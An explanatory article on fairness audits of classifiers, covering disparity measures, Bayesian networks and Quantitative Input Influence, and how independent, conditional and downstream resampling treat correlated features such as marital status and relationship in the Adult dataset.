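# Bayesian networks for correlated features in fairness audits under a modified input distribution

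## Fairness audits, changed input distributions and Bayesian networks

A fairness audit checks how an automated decision system treats different groups of people. The system is usually a classifier, which is a program that takes a list of a person's features, like age, education and income, and returns a decision, such as whether to grant a loan. The auditor picks a feature that divides people into groups, such as sex, race or age, and compares how often the classifier decides in favour of each group. This feature is called the protected attribute.

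The result of a fairness audit depends on which people the auditor tests the classifier on. Some auditors use the records they have. Others change the distribution of one feature to see what the difference between groups depends on, but this can produce people who could not exist, such as a husband who has never married. One way to keep the changed population plausible is to use a Bayesian network, which consists of a graph showing which features depend on which, and tables of probabilities.

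### What the auditor has

An outside auditor can often only submit a description to the system and read the decision. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) gives the example of a credit approval system whose auditor cannot see the model's parameters or training data, and where each query may be costly.

An auditor can take query inputs from a dataset of real people or from a population model, which is an explicit probability model of the people to be judged. Ghosh, Basu and Meel use a population model in *Algorithmic Fairness Verification with Graphical Models*. Their program takes a classifier and a probability distribution over the features, and computes how likely each group is to get a favourable decision. The program needs the classifier's formula, which an auditor with only query access lacks, but that auditor can still draw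 people at random from a population model and submit them to the classifier one at a time.

### The parity gap and the disparate impact ratio

Suppose a lender approves 60 of every 100 men who apply and 45 of every 100 women. The parity gap, which much of the literature calls the statistical parity difference, is the difference between the two rates, 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. The disparate impact ratio is the disadvantaged group's rate divided by the advantaged group's, 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75. With more than two groups, Ghosh and colleagues compare the highest rate with the lowest.

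The two measures can give quite different impressions. If the lender approved 2% of men and 1% of women, the gap would be 0.01, which looks negligible, but the ratio would be 0.5.

The usual threshold for the ratio is 0.8. This 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, comes from US guidelines on hiring tests that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) adopted jointly with three other government bodies. Under the rule, enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio of 0.75 would fall below this threshold. Even under the guidelines, this is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small.

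Its legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called the guidelines unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), arguing that they allow liability for unequal outcomes without regard to the employer's likely intent. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines from January 2027, without changing how other agencies apply them. This doesn't affect the ratio as a measurement, and researchers can still use 0.8 as a cut-off.

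Both measures are group fairness measures, and others of this kind also use the true outcome. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among people who merit approval, such as borrowers who would repay. Equalized odds requires equal rates both among those people and among people who do not merit approval. A classifier can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, Pitsiorlas and colleagues trained one model under a constraint that reduced its parity gap to 0.004, but its equal opportunity gap was 0.32. The parity gap and the ratio are more practical for audits that change the population, because a person the auditor has made up has no true outcome on record. Equal opportunity therefore cannot be computed unless the population model also covers outcomes.

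### Why the input distribution matters

The input distribution is the probability of each combination of feature values among the people the classifier judges. Write f(x) = 1 if the classifier approves a person with features x, and f(x) = 0 if it does not. The approval rate of group g is then

rate(g) = sum over all x of P(x | g) × f(x),

where P(x | g) is the share of group g that has features x. The classifier supplies f and the population supplies P, so the parity gap and the ratio describe the two together.

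Ghosh and colleagues have an example that makes the point rather well, although they use it for something else. A classifier decides who is eligible for health insurance from income, fitness and age. It approves applicants under 40 with probability 0.86 and applicants of 40 or over with probability 0.24, a parity gap of 0.62 and a ratio of about 0.28. The rule it learned is to approve when

9.37 × income + 9.75 × fitness − 0.34 × age ≥ 9.4,

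with age equal to 1 for the older group and 0 for the younger. The weight on age is tiny. An older applicant can make up for it with 0.036 more income (0.34 / 9.37), on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Most of the gap very probably comes from the population, in which income and fitness have different distributions in the two age groups. Give both groups the same distribution and this classifier would look close to even-handed. The reverse can happen as well: a lender that demands a higher income from women than from men will show no gap at all in a town where women earn enough more.

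The 80% rule allows for changes in the applicant pool. Under the EEOC's text, a ratio below 0.8 may not count as adverse impact if special recruiting has made the pool of minority or female candidates "atypical of the normal pool of applicants from that group". For example, a recruitment drive that brings in many women with less experience lowers the women's pass rate even though the test has not changed.

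### Why an auditor would change it

One reason to change the input distribution is to find out which feature produces a gap. If the auditor changes the distribution of income but not the classifier, and the gap shrinks, then the gap depended at least partly on income. Quantitative Input Influence measures how much each feature matters by redrawing that feature independently of all the others.

US employment law raises a similar question. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must isolate the specific employment practice responsible for a disparity. The Office of Legal Counsel cites the case and wants courts to apply that requirement strictly. A feature in a classifier is not quite an employment practice, but the overall gap does little to explain where a disparity comes from.

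The other reason is to find out how the classifier would treat a different population. A lender may be about to open in a new region, or its applicants may have changed since it trained the model. The EEOC's exception for atypical applicant pools also raises the question of what the ratio would have been with the normal applicants.

In both cases, the auditor works with the real input distribution and a modified version of it, in which the auditor has changed how one or more features are drawn.

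Many audits don't modify the input distribution. Pitsiorlas and colleagues (2026) audit on a fixed pool of cases, and one of their two pools comes from the Adult dataset, which appears in several later examples. Adult is a table of people from the 1994 US census, with columns such as age, education, marital status and sex. The usual task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000.

The auditor shuffles the pool and queries the classifier on one person at a time. After each answer, a statistical test compares how well the answers so far fit a parity gap above 0.05 with how well they fit a gap of 0.05 or less. The audit stops when the evidence is strong enough either way, or after 4,000 queries. For a small neural network trained on Adult, with a gap of 0.17 over the whole pool, the auditor found a violation in all 20 runs and needed 191 queries on average. A network of the same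 design trained on Californian census survey data had a gap of 0.09, closer to the 0.05 tolerance. Auditing it took 2,349 queries on average, and 5 of the 20 runs ended without a verdict.

Such an audit uses only real people's records, so the classifier is never tested on impossible combinations of features. However, Pitsiorlas and colleagues state that their verdicts hold for the pool and not for "an unobserved population beyond it". The procedure also does not show which feature the gap comes from, or what would happen if the applicants changed. To answer those questions, the auditor has to create records that are not in the pool, and needs some estimate of which combinations of features are likely.

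### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

This example uses invented numbers for a population with three features: age (under 30, or 30 and over), education (degree or no degree) and income (high or low).

| Age | Share of applicants | Chance of a degree | Chance of high income without a degree | Chance of high income with a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
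| 30 and over | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A joint probability is the probability of a full combination of values. The chance that an applicant is under 30, has a degree and has a high income is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.018. There are eight such combinations, and their probabilities add up to 1. These eight probabilities make up the joint distribution, which is the input distribution in an audit.

A marginal probability is the probability that one feature has a given value, regardless of the other features. The probabilities of the four combinations with a high income add up to 0.336, so about a third of all applicants have a high income.

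A conditional probability is the probability of one thing among the people for whom another is true. P(high income | under 30) is the share of applicants who are under 30 and have a high income, divided by the share who are under 30, which is 0.042 / 0.3 = 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.42 for applicants of 30 and over. If a lender approves exactly the applicants with a high income, these are its approval rates for the two groups. This rule does not use age, but the parity gap between the age groups is 0.28 and the disparate impact ratio is one third.

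### The Bayesian network

An auditor could list the whole joint distribution of three yes-or-no features, but the list for ten has 1,024 entries, and real datasets have more features, with more values each. A Bayesian network, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1985, stores the same information in smaller tables.

A Bayesian network has two parts. The first is a directed graph with one node per feature and arrows between some of the nodes, arranged so that following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. If an arrow runs from age to income, age is a parent of income and income is a child of age. The second part is a conditional probability table for each feature, which gives the probabilities of the feature's values for each combination of its parents' values. If a feature has no parents, its table contains only its marginal probabilities.

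In the example, arrows run from age to education, from age to income and from education to income. The table for age is the second column above, the table for education is the third, and the last two columns make up the table for income. The joint distribution is the product of the tables:

P(x1, ..., xn) = product over i of P(xi | parents of xi).

For three features this is P(age) × P(education | age) × P(income | age, education), the multiplication that gave 0.018 above.

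The network needs fewer numbers because it leaves out arrows between some features. If ten yes-or-no features have at most two parents each, each table needs at most four numbers, so at most 40 numbers replace the 1,024. But leaving out an arrow also makes an assumption about the population. Ghosh and colleagues give the general rule that, given the values of its parents, a feature is independent of every other feature that is not one of its descendants (its children, their children and so on).

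If the auditor left out the arrow from age to income, the network would model income as independent of age among people with the same education, which is false in the invented population. The income table would average over the age groups, giving a chance of high income of about 0.23 without a degree and 0.55 with one. The lender's estimated approval rates would then be 0.29 for the young and 0.36 for the rest. The ratio of these rates, 0.82, would pass the 80% rule, although the true ratio is one third.

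To sample a person from a network, the auditor draws each feature after its parents. The auditor first draws an age from its table, say under 30, and then draws education from the row for that age group, which gives a 0.2 chance of a degree. If the result is no degree, the auditor draws income from the entry for people under 30 without a degree, which gives a 0.1 chance of a high income. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times and submits everyone to the classifier, which requires only query access. The approval rates of the sampled groups approximate the rates for the modelled population. Combinations with probability zero in the tables never appear in the sample. For example, if the education table gives a seventeen-year-old no chance of a doctorate, the sample will contain no seventeen-year-olds with doctorates. A combination with probability zero in the real input distribution is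 called an impossible input.

The same structure lets an auditor change the population one piece at a time. Suppose the auditor wants to know how the lender would treat applicants if young people had degrees as often as older ones. The auditor changes the 0.2 in the education table to 0.4 and keeps the rest. The income table still applies, so young applicants drawn from the modified distribution have incomes consistent with their new education. Their approval rate rises from 0.14 to 0.18, and the parity gap falls from 0.28 to 0.24. In this population, then, the difference in education accounts for only a small part of the gap.

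The auditor usually learns the network from data. To learn the graph, a program either searches for one that fits the records well without too many arrows or tests which features are independent of each other. People who know the subject can also add or forbid arrows. The program then fills in the tables by calculating, among the records with each combination of parent values, the share with each value of the child. Both steps get harder as the number of features grows, and so does calculating probabilities from the finished network.

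## Quantitative Input Influence: resampling one feature independently

An auditor who finds a parity gap can resample one feature at a time and measure the gap again after each change. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) generalized this idea in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. They assume the auditor can submit any input to the classifier, see every decision, and read the dataset of people it classifies.

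### How the method redraws a feature

To resample marital status independently, for example, the auditor takes each record in the dataset, replaces its marital status with that of another record chosen at random, and leaves its other features unchanged. The auditor then runs the classifier on the altered record. Each marital status appears as often as it does in the population, but it is no longer related to the person's age, sex or income.

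In symbols, X is a random person from the input distribution, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same person with feature i replaced by an independent draw Uᵢ. Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, a follow-up that shares two authors with the original, write the modified distribution as a product:

P(X₋ᵢUᵢ = x) = P(x₋ᵢ) × P(xᵢ),

where x₋ᵢ stands for all the features except i. The first factor is the joint distribution of the other features, so their correlations with each other survive. The second is the marginal distribution of feature i. Multiplying the two makes feature i independent of everything else.

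The influence of feature i is then

influence = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ).

Q, the quantity of interest, can be any number that describes how the classifier behaves on a distribution, such as an approval rate or a parity gap. The auditor doesn't need a population model to resample a feature, because the dataset supplies both factors. Copying a value from one record to another takes almost no work.

### One person, a group and the gap between groups

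For one person, Q is the chance that the classifier approves them. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant, but approves 30 of 100 copies of her application in which the auditor has redrawn her income. Her chance of approval goes from 0 to 0.3, so the influence of income is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. The minus sign means that her real income lowered her chance of approval. To explain a decision regardless of its direction, Datta and colleagues use the probability that the redraw changes it, which is 0.3 here. The average of this probability over the population is the share of decisions that a redraw would flip. They call it average influence and use it to rank features.

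For a group, such as women, Q is the group's approval rate. A feature's influence is the women's real approval rate minus the rate for the same women after the redraw.

For the gap between groups, Q is the parity gap as an absolute value:

Q = |P(approved | in the group) − P(approved | not in the group)|.

"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" starts from the disparate impact ratio and the 80% rule, but uses the difference between the groups' approval rates instead because the ratio is unstable when the classifier approves few people. In its formula, a positive influence means that the gap shrinks when the auditor resamples the feature, so the classifier's use of that feature was widening the gap.

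In all these calculations, people stay in their original group. If the auditor redraws sex and a woman's record changes to "male", the classifier receives "male" as input, but its decision still counts towards the women's approval rate. The calculation therefore shows what the women's approval rate would be if the classifier received a random entry for their sex.

The invented lender that approves exactly the applicants with a high income had a parity gap of 0.28 between the age groups. If the auditor redraws income independently, people in both groups have a high income with probability 0.336, so the gap disappears and income has an influence of 0.28. If the auditor redraws education, no decision changes because the lender does not use education, so education has an influence of zero. Giving young people more degrees narrowed the gap earlier only because their incomes rose too, whereas redrawing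 education independently leaves each person's income unchanged.

### Why the authors break correlations

Datta and colleagues deliberately break the correlations between features, and they explain why with the example of a moving company that uses a classifier to hire people. The classifier receives each applicant's age, sex, weight-lifting ability, marital status and education. In the example, men can lift more on average, and the company hires more of them. An auditor who looks only at who gets hired cannot tell whether the classifier uses sex or lifting ability, because both are correlated with the decision. The difference matters legally because a company can defend a test of lifting ability as a business necessity.

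The classifier approves 20% of the women. When the auditor replaces each woman's sex with a random value, the number of approvals stays the same. When the auditor randomizes lifting ability instead, the hiring of women goes up by 20%. The auditor concludes that lifting ability affects this classifier's treatment of women more than sex does. The second test works because the auditor draws the replacement lifting abilities from the whole population, including men. If the auditor had drawn them only from other women, the approval rate would have stayed about the same, and the test would not have revealed the influence of lifting ability.

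Sen and colleagues describe a harder case, in which age and income are strongly correlated, so that young people have low incomes and older people have high ones. One credit classifier uses only income, another uses only age, and a third uses both. All three make nearly the same predictions for real applicants, so an auditor can't tell them apart by testing more real applicants. The auditor can tell them apart by holding age fixed and varying income, which means testing combinations of age and income that almost no real people have. Sen and colleagues compare this to biologists altering a mouse's genes to find out what the genes do.

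The method therefore measures the direct use of a feature. *Latent Factor Interpretations for Collaborative Filtering* (2017), which applies the method to film recommendations, contrasts this with use through other, correlated features. Whether an auditor should test on such people at all is disputed. One defence, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), is that an algorithm's inputs are separate from the person's true features, so an auditor can change the inputs without assuming anything about what causes what in the world.

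### Results on Adult and the arrests data

Datta and colleagues tested the method on two datasets: Adult and the arrests data, which came from a US survey that followed young people born between 1980 and 1984. The classifier for the arrests data uses age, sex, race, region, drug use and smoking to predict whether a person has ever been arrested. It stands in for a system that selects people for the police to visit, so a positive decision is bad for the person. The gap is the difference in how often the classifier flags each group. Both applications are hypothetical.

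The first experiment used four kinds of classifier, each trained once with sex among the inputs and once without. Logistic regression adds up weighted features, and a kernel support vector machine (SVM) compares each person with examples from training. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the features, and a decision forest combines many trees. In each cell below, the first number is for the version trained with sex and the second is for the version trained without it.

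| Classifier | Adult: group disparity | Adult: average influence of sex | Arrests: group disparity | Arrests: average influence of sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.286, 0.295 | 0.036, 0 | 0.298, 0.301 | 0.135, 0 |
| Kernel SVM | 0.377, 0.312 | 0.044, 0 | 0.033, 0.096 | 0.149, 0 |
| Decision tree | 0.302, 0.377 | 0.023, 0 | 0.335, 0.228 | 0.116, 0 |
| Decision forest | 0.315, 0.302 | 0.012, 0 | 0.223, 0.129 | 0.109, 0 |

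Removing sex from the inputs of the logistic classifier for Adult barely changes its group disparity, which rises from 0.286 to 0.295, or the correlation between sex and the decision, which falls from 0.218 to 0.215. But the average influence of sex, which is the share of decisions that flip when sex is redrawn, falls from 0.036 to zero. Someone who looked only at outcomes would barely notice that the classifier had stopped using sex. Removing sex changes the disparity of some other classifiers more, lowering it from 0.335 to 0.228 for the decision tree for arrests but raising it from 0.302 to 0.377 for the tree for Adult.

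The method guarantees the zeros, because a classifier that never receives a person's sex cannot react when the auditor changes it. The experiment is more useful as evidence against the outcome measures. It is not entirely clear what the disparity figures are. The paper calls them a ratio in the text and group disparity in the caption, but elsewhere it describes computing differences, which suggests the parity gap. On either reading, the figure for logistic regression on Adult barely changes.

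Ranking all the features of a decision forest by average influence put marital status first in Adult, followed by occupation, relationship (the person's place in the household, such as husband or child) and capital gain. Sex and race were much further down. In the arrests data, drug history came first, then sex, then smoking history.

The ranking changes when the quantity of interest is the gap between men and women. The paper's charts and text count a fall in this gap as negative influence, while its formula makes it positive. In Adult, redrawing marital status shrank the gap by 0.09, and redrawing sex itself shrank it by 0.07. Redrawing relationship widened it by 0.09. The paper describes marital status as having the largest influence on the gap, although to two decimals relationship has an equally large effect in the opposite direction. Occupation, age, working hours and both education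 columns each shrank the gap by about 0.02.

In the arrests data, redrawing drug history widened the racial gap by 0.08, and redrawing smoking history widened it by 0.05. Redrawing race shrank the gap by only 0.01. By this measure, the classifier's use of drug history made the gap smaller, even though drug history is correlated with race and an auditor might suspect it of producing the gap. This effect is hard to see without intervening on the inputs.

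"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" also tests the method on artificially added discrimination. People were assigned ZIP codes at random, and in a fraction of those codes everyone in the protected group automatically received a negative decision. As that fraction increased, the average influence of sex in the Adult dataset rose almost linearly. The influence of marital status fell because it decided the outcome for fewer people. This is reassuring about direct discrimination, the kind the method is meant to detect.

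In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) study the same question with the same data. They divide the difference between men and women in Adult into feature contributions that add up to the whole. Under most of the five division rules they tried, age and weekly hours counted against women and marital status counted against men. The marital status result looks like the opposite of the 2016 one, but the two may not conflict, because the classifiers differ and the newer method drops features instead of redrawing them as Datta and colleagues do.

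The calculations are fast for most classifiers. On an Intel i7 computer with 4 GB of memory, measuring influence on the gap with 37,000 samples of Adult took 0.56 seconds for logistic regression, 0.57 for the decision tree and 0.73 for the forest. The kernel SVM took 234.93 seconds because it computes many distances for each decision. Measuring average influence took between 0.77 and 1.12 seconds for the three fast classifiers and 322.82 seconds for the SVM.

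### The never-married husband

The marital status and relationship columns in the Adult dataset overlap. Its page in the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists seven values for marital status, including "Never-married", "Divorced" and "Married-civ-spouse" (married to a civilian), and six for relationship, including "Husband", "Wife", "Own-child" and "Unmarried". If the auditor resamples marital status and leaves relationship unchanged, some records will contain both "Husband" and "Never-married".

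Independent resampling produces contradictory records fairly often. According to YData's *census report* (2024), which counts the values in 32,561 Adult records, 40.5% of the people are husbands and 32.8% have never married. Independent resampling multiplies the two shares, so about 13% of the altered records, or some 4,300, describe husbands who have never married. *CuTS* (2023), which presents a system for generating synthetic tables, gives a broader example rule for Adult, that a person who is divorced or has never married cannot be a husband or a wife. The same calculation shows that about 21% of the altered records break that rule. Another 5% combine "Unmarried" with "Married-civ-spouse".

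Redrawing sex causes a similar problem. *An Algorithm for the Discovery of Independence from Data* (2021) reports one female husband and three male wives in the full dataset of 48,842 records, and treats all four as likely mistakes because the data predates same-sex marriage in the United States. Redrawing sex independently would make about 17% of the records female husbands or male wives.

Marital status, relationship and sex have the most influence on the gap by sex, and they are strongly correlated. Redrawing relationship, for instance, turns 40.5% of the never-married women into husbands. The published results do not separate the influence of plausible records from that of impossible inputs like these. The 0.09 for marital status may therefore reflect how the classifier treats single and married people, or it may partly reflect how it treats husbands who have never married.

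A classifier learns from real records, so training does not constrain how it classifies a never-married husband. Sen and colleagues prove that when redrawing a feature often produces inputs that are rare in the real data, the feature's influence can differ greatly between classifiers that make almost the same decisions on real people. For example, two classifiers for Adult could agree on every real person, while one reverses its decision whenever a redraw makes a spouse divorced or never-married and the other never does. The average influence of marital status would then differ between them by about 0.2.

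### Redrawing several features together

Datta and colleagues also define the influence of a set of features, because redrawing one feature at a time can miss features that matter only together. Suppose a lender in the invented population used earlier approves only people who are 30 or over and have a high income, and it refuses an applicant who is under 30 with a low income. If the auditor redraws her age, her income is still too low, and if the auditor redraws her income, she is still too young. Both features therefore have zero influence on her refusal, and telling her so would be misleading. This also happens with real classifiers. Every individual feature had zero influence for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined in Adult.

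The definition has the same form as before:

influence of set S = Q(X) − Q(X with every feature in S redrawn together).

To redraw the set, the auditor copies all of its features from the same second record, so the applicant receives the age and income of one real person. The redraw changes the applicant's refusal if that person is 30 or over and has a high income, which has probability 0.7 × 0.42 = 0.294. If the auditor had copied the age from one person and the income from another, the probability would have been 0.7 × 0.336 = 0.235. The joint draw gives the higher number because it preserves the correlation between age and income.

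Quantitative Input Influence divides this influence between the features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's joint result among its members. The auditor redraws the features one after another, notes how much each step adds, and averages over every possible order. For the young applicant, the first feature always adds nothing and the second adds 0.294, so age and income get 0.147 each. These reports take longer to compute: 6.85 seconds for logistic regression, 7.78 for the decision tree, 9.30 for the forest, and 2,522.3 (about 42 minutes) for the kernel SVM.

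Drawing a set of features jointly prevents some inconsistent records. If the auditor copies marital status and relationship from the same record, the draw doesn't create never-married husbands. But it still ignores the features outside the set. A woman can receive "Husband, Married-civ-spouse" from a man's record, and about 17% of the altered records are again female husbands or male wives. The auditor can add sex to the set, but age is still outside it, so the draw can mark a seventeen-year-old as widowed.

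Enlarging the set also changes what the auditor measures, because the joint influence of marital status, relationship and sex does not isolate the influence of marital status. If the set contains every feature, each altered record is a copy of another real person's record, so no impossible inputs remain. But both groups then have the same approval rate whatever the classifier does, so the parity gap is zero and the set's influence equals the original gap, which the auditor already knew.

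The Shapley value also involves unrealistic combinations of features, because it uses feature sets of all sizes. One example in the paper is Mr. X, a 23-year-old who left school after the 11th grade, has never married and has the relationship value "Own-child". The classifier put him in the low-income class despite capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have a low income, so he might suspect that his ethnicity or country of origin caused the decision. In his transparency report, the most influential features are instead marital status, relationship and education. But in every order, the auditor redraws either marital status or relationship before the other, which creates versions of Mr. X with a new value for one and his original value for the other. When relationship is redrawn first, about 40% of these versions are never-married husbands.

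### The choice of distribution

Datta and colleagues present the independent draw as one option among several. They write that an auditor may use a different intervention "depending on the specific causal question at hand", and they allow the replacement values to come from any distribution. In their notation, π(x) is the probability of a real person x, and πinter(u) is the probability of a set of replacement values u. The auditor draws the pair with probability

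π(x) × πinter(u).

The one alternative they work through is to use the same fixed replacement every time. For example, to find out why the classifier treated person A differently from person B, the auditor replaces A's values with B's. For questions about group disparity, they consider the feature's overall distribution the natural choice, since the question gives no reason to use another. They leave a thorough study of the alternatives to future work.

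This general formula still cannot rule out the never-married husband while letting marital status vary. It multiplies two separate probabilities, so the replacement cannot depend on the person who receives it. To keep the record plausible, the auditor has to draw a husband's marital status from the statuses that husbands have. This is called conditional resampling, and it replaces πinter(u) with a probability conditional on the person's other features. The auditor can no longer copy a value from a random record, and a dataset will often contain few or no other people who match on every remaining feature. The auditor therefore has to estimate the conditional probabilities another way, such as with a Bayesian network.

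## A hiring example resampled in three ways

A small hiring example shows how conditional, independent, and downstream resampling differ. In downstream resampling, the auditor draws a feature afresh without regard to its parents in the network, then redraws its descendants from their tables. The moving company in the example comes from Datta and colleagues, but the applicants and numbers are invented.

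### The applicants and the two hiring rules

Half of the applicants are men. 80% of the men and 20% of the women can lift a standard load. Of the applicants who can lift it, 60% hold a lifting certificate, whatever their sex. Nobody else can hold one, because the test for the certificate is to lift the load. The Bayesian network is sex → L → C, where L is the ability to lift the load and C is the certificate.

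The company is considering two hiring rules. Rule A hires every certificate holder, and Rule B hires every certificate holder who can lift the load. Since every certificate holder can lift the load, the rules make the same decision about every possible applicant. They differ only on certificate holders who cannot lift the load, which are impossible inputs. Both rules hire 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the men and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 of the women, which gives a parity gap of 0.36 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.25.

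To find out how lifting ability relates to the gap, the auditor resamples L in each of the three ways. This table shows the share of all applicants with each combination of features, first in the real input distribution and then in the three modified ones.

| Sex | Can lift (L) | Certificate (C) | Real | Independent | Conditional | Downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Yes | Yes | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
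| Man | Yes | No | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Man | No | Yes | 0 | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Man | No | No | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Woman | Yes | Yes | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Woman | Yes | No | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Woman | No | Yes | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman | No | No | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

### Independent resampling

Half of all applicants can lift the load, so the auditor sets L to "yes" with probability 0.5 for every applicant and leaves sex and C unchanged. Certificate holders make up 30% of the applicants. Half of them now have L set to "no", so 15% of the inputs are impossible.

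Rule A does not use L, so it hires the same people as before. Its gap stays at 0.36, and the influence of L on Rule A is 0. Rule B now rejects half of the certificate holders. It hires 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24 of the men and 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06 of the women, a gap of 0.18. The influence of L on Rule B is therefore 0.36 − 0.18 = 0.18.

Only the impossible inputs separate the two rules, so any method that avoids such inputs will give both rules the same influence.

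Adding the lifting requirement to Rule A would not change the outcome for any real applicant, so the positive influence of 0.18 does not mean that Rule B's use of lifting ability widens the gap. The women also do worse after the redraw, as their hiring rate falls from 0.12 to 0.06. The gap shrinks because the men's higher rate also halves, from 0.48 to 0.24. The disparate impact ratio is still 0.06 / 0.24 = 0.25, so an auditor who used the ratio would find that L had no influence on Rule B either.

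Apart from sampling noise, a non-zero influence proves that the program reads the feature. The influence can still be zero when the program reads the feature, because changes among men and women can cancel out in the gap.

### Conditional resampling

In conditional resampling, the auditor redraws L given the applicant's sex and C. Every certificate holder can lift the load, so they all keep L = "yes". Each man without a certificate gets "yes" with probability 0.16 / 0.26 = 0.62, the share of such men who can lift the load. For women without a certificate, the probability is 0.04 / 0.44 = 0.09.

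About 20% of applicants get a different value of L, but within each group as many people gain the ability to lift the load as lose it. For example, the share of applicants who are men without a certificate and can lift the load is 0.26 × (0.16 / 0.26) = 0.16, as before. The joint distribution does not change, so both rules keep their gap of 0.36 and both influences are 0.

The same thing happens with any classifier and any set of features. Let P be the input distribution, P′ the modified distribution and i the feature that the auditor redraws given all the others. Then

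P′(x) = P(x₋ᵢ) × P(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ) = P(x), and so

influence of i = Q(P) − Q(P′) = 0.

The first line is the definition of conditional probability. The second follows because Q, the group-level measure, depends only on the classifier and the distribution. P(xᵢ | x₋ᵢ) is the full conditional distribution of feature i. Statisticians use this result in the Gibbs sampler, which draws samples from a complicated distribution by redrawing one feature at a time. *A categorical account of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm* (2026) calls it a classical result that these redraws leave the distribution unchanged.

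The result is a serious limitation for an audit. Suppose another company hires everyone who can lift the load, with or without a certificate, so L is the only feature it uses. Its gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Conditional resampling reverses about 20% of its decisions, but the gap is still 0.6, so L has an influence of zero. In practice the auditor has to estimate the conditional probabilities, and the influence may come out slightly above or below zero because of estimation error or sampling noise.

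The proof requires the protected attribute to be among the fixed features. If the auditor redraws L given C but not sex, men and women without a certificate all get "yes" with probability 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29, and this company's gap falls from 0.6 to 0.26. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a general method that redraws a feature given any chosen set of other features. Choosing none of the other features gives independent resampling, and choosing all of them gives conditional resampling. *xplainfi* (2026), an R package, lets the analyst choose the set.

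The proof also covers only measures that depend on the features and the decisions. Conditional feature importance, which Ewald and colleagues review, measures how much a model's predictions worsen after conditional resampling. It compares the predictions with the true outcome, and the redraw breaks the link between the feature and that outcome. Suppose the true outcome is whether a new employee can lift the load. The company that hires everyone who can lift makes the right decision every time on the real records, but only about 80% of the time after the redraw. L therefore adds information that sex and the certificate do not provide. The parity gap does not use the true outcome, so it does not reflect this drop in accuracy.

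### Downstream resampling

In downstream resampling, the auditor again sets L to "yes" with probability 0.5 for every applicant, regardless of sex. The auditor then replaces the old certificates with new draws from the table for C, where the probability of having a certificate is 0.6 for people who can lift the load and 0 for everyone else. No impossible inputs appear, because each person's certificate now depends on their new value of L.

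Both rules hire 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of the men and 0.3 of the women. The gap is 0, so L has an influence of 0.36 on each rule. The women's hiring rate rises from 0.12 to 0.3, which it does not do under independent resampling, and the men's falls from 0.48 to 0.3.

The auditor redraws the certificate but not the applicant's sex, because the arrow runs from sex to L. *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013) explains the principle with a sprinkler. Seeing that a sprinkler is on is evidence that the season is dry, but turning it on yourself is not. Similarly, an applicant who can lift the load is a man with probability 0.8, but teaching an applicant to lift it does not make them more likely to be a man. The calculation therefore treats the arrows as causal, and it would give a different answer if the arrow between L and C were reversed.

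Rule A does not use L, but L still has an influence of 0.36 on it because lifting ability determines who can get a certificate. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes et al., 2020) gives a similar example, in which a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. The season gets no credit for the prediction under independent draws but gets some under a causal calculation, because it affects the temperature.

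This matters when a company says it does not use a particular feature. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) study proxies in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*. A proxy is a feature that depends on the protected attribute and that the auditor thinks should not affect the decision. They prove that withholding a proxy from the program is enough to stop it from affecting the decision if no directed path runs from the proxy to the features the program uses. In the hiring example, the arrow from L to C is such a path. Under Rule A, the chance of being hired is 0.6 if the auditor sets L to "yes" and 0 if the auditor sets L to "no".

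Social scientists use similar calculations to study gaps between groups. In *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, Yu and Elwert (2023) divide a gap into components, one of which comes from a difference in how common some factor is. They calculate this component by multiplying that difference by the factor's average effect in the disadvantaged group. In the hiring example, this is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.6 = 0.36, which is the whole gap.

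Jackson and VanderWeele (2017), in *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities*, apply the idea to wages in a US survey. Black men in the sample earned about a third less than white men, a difference of 0.41 in the logarithm of hourly wages. They estimated what would happen if Black men's scores on an aptitude test in their youth had the same distribution as white men's, while the two groups' childhood circumstances stayed as they were. The gap would fall to 0.14, a reduction of 66%. Equalizing childhood circumstances alone would reduce it by 26%, and equalizing both by 74%. The estimate of 0.14 is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 0.10. It also assumes the analysis accounts for everything that affects both test scores and wages.

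### What each influence measures

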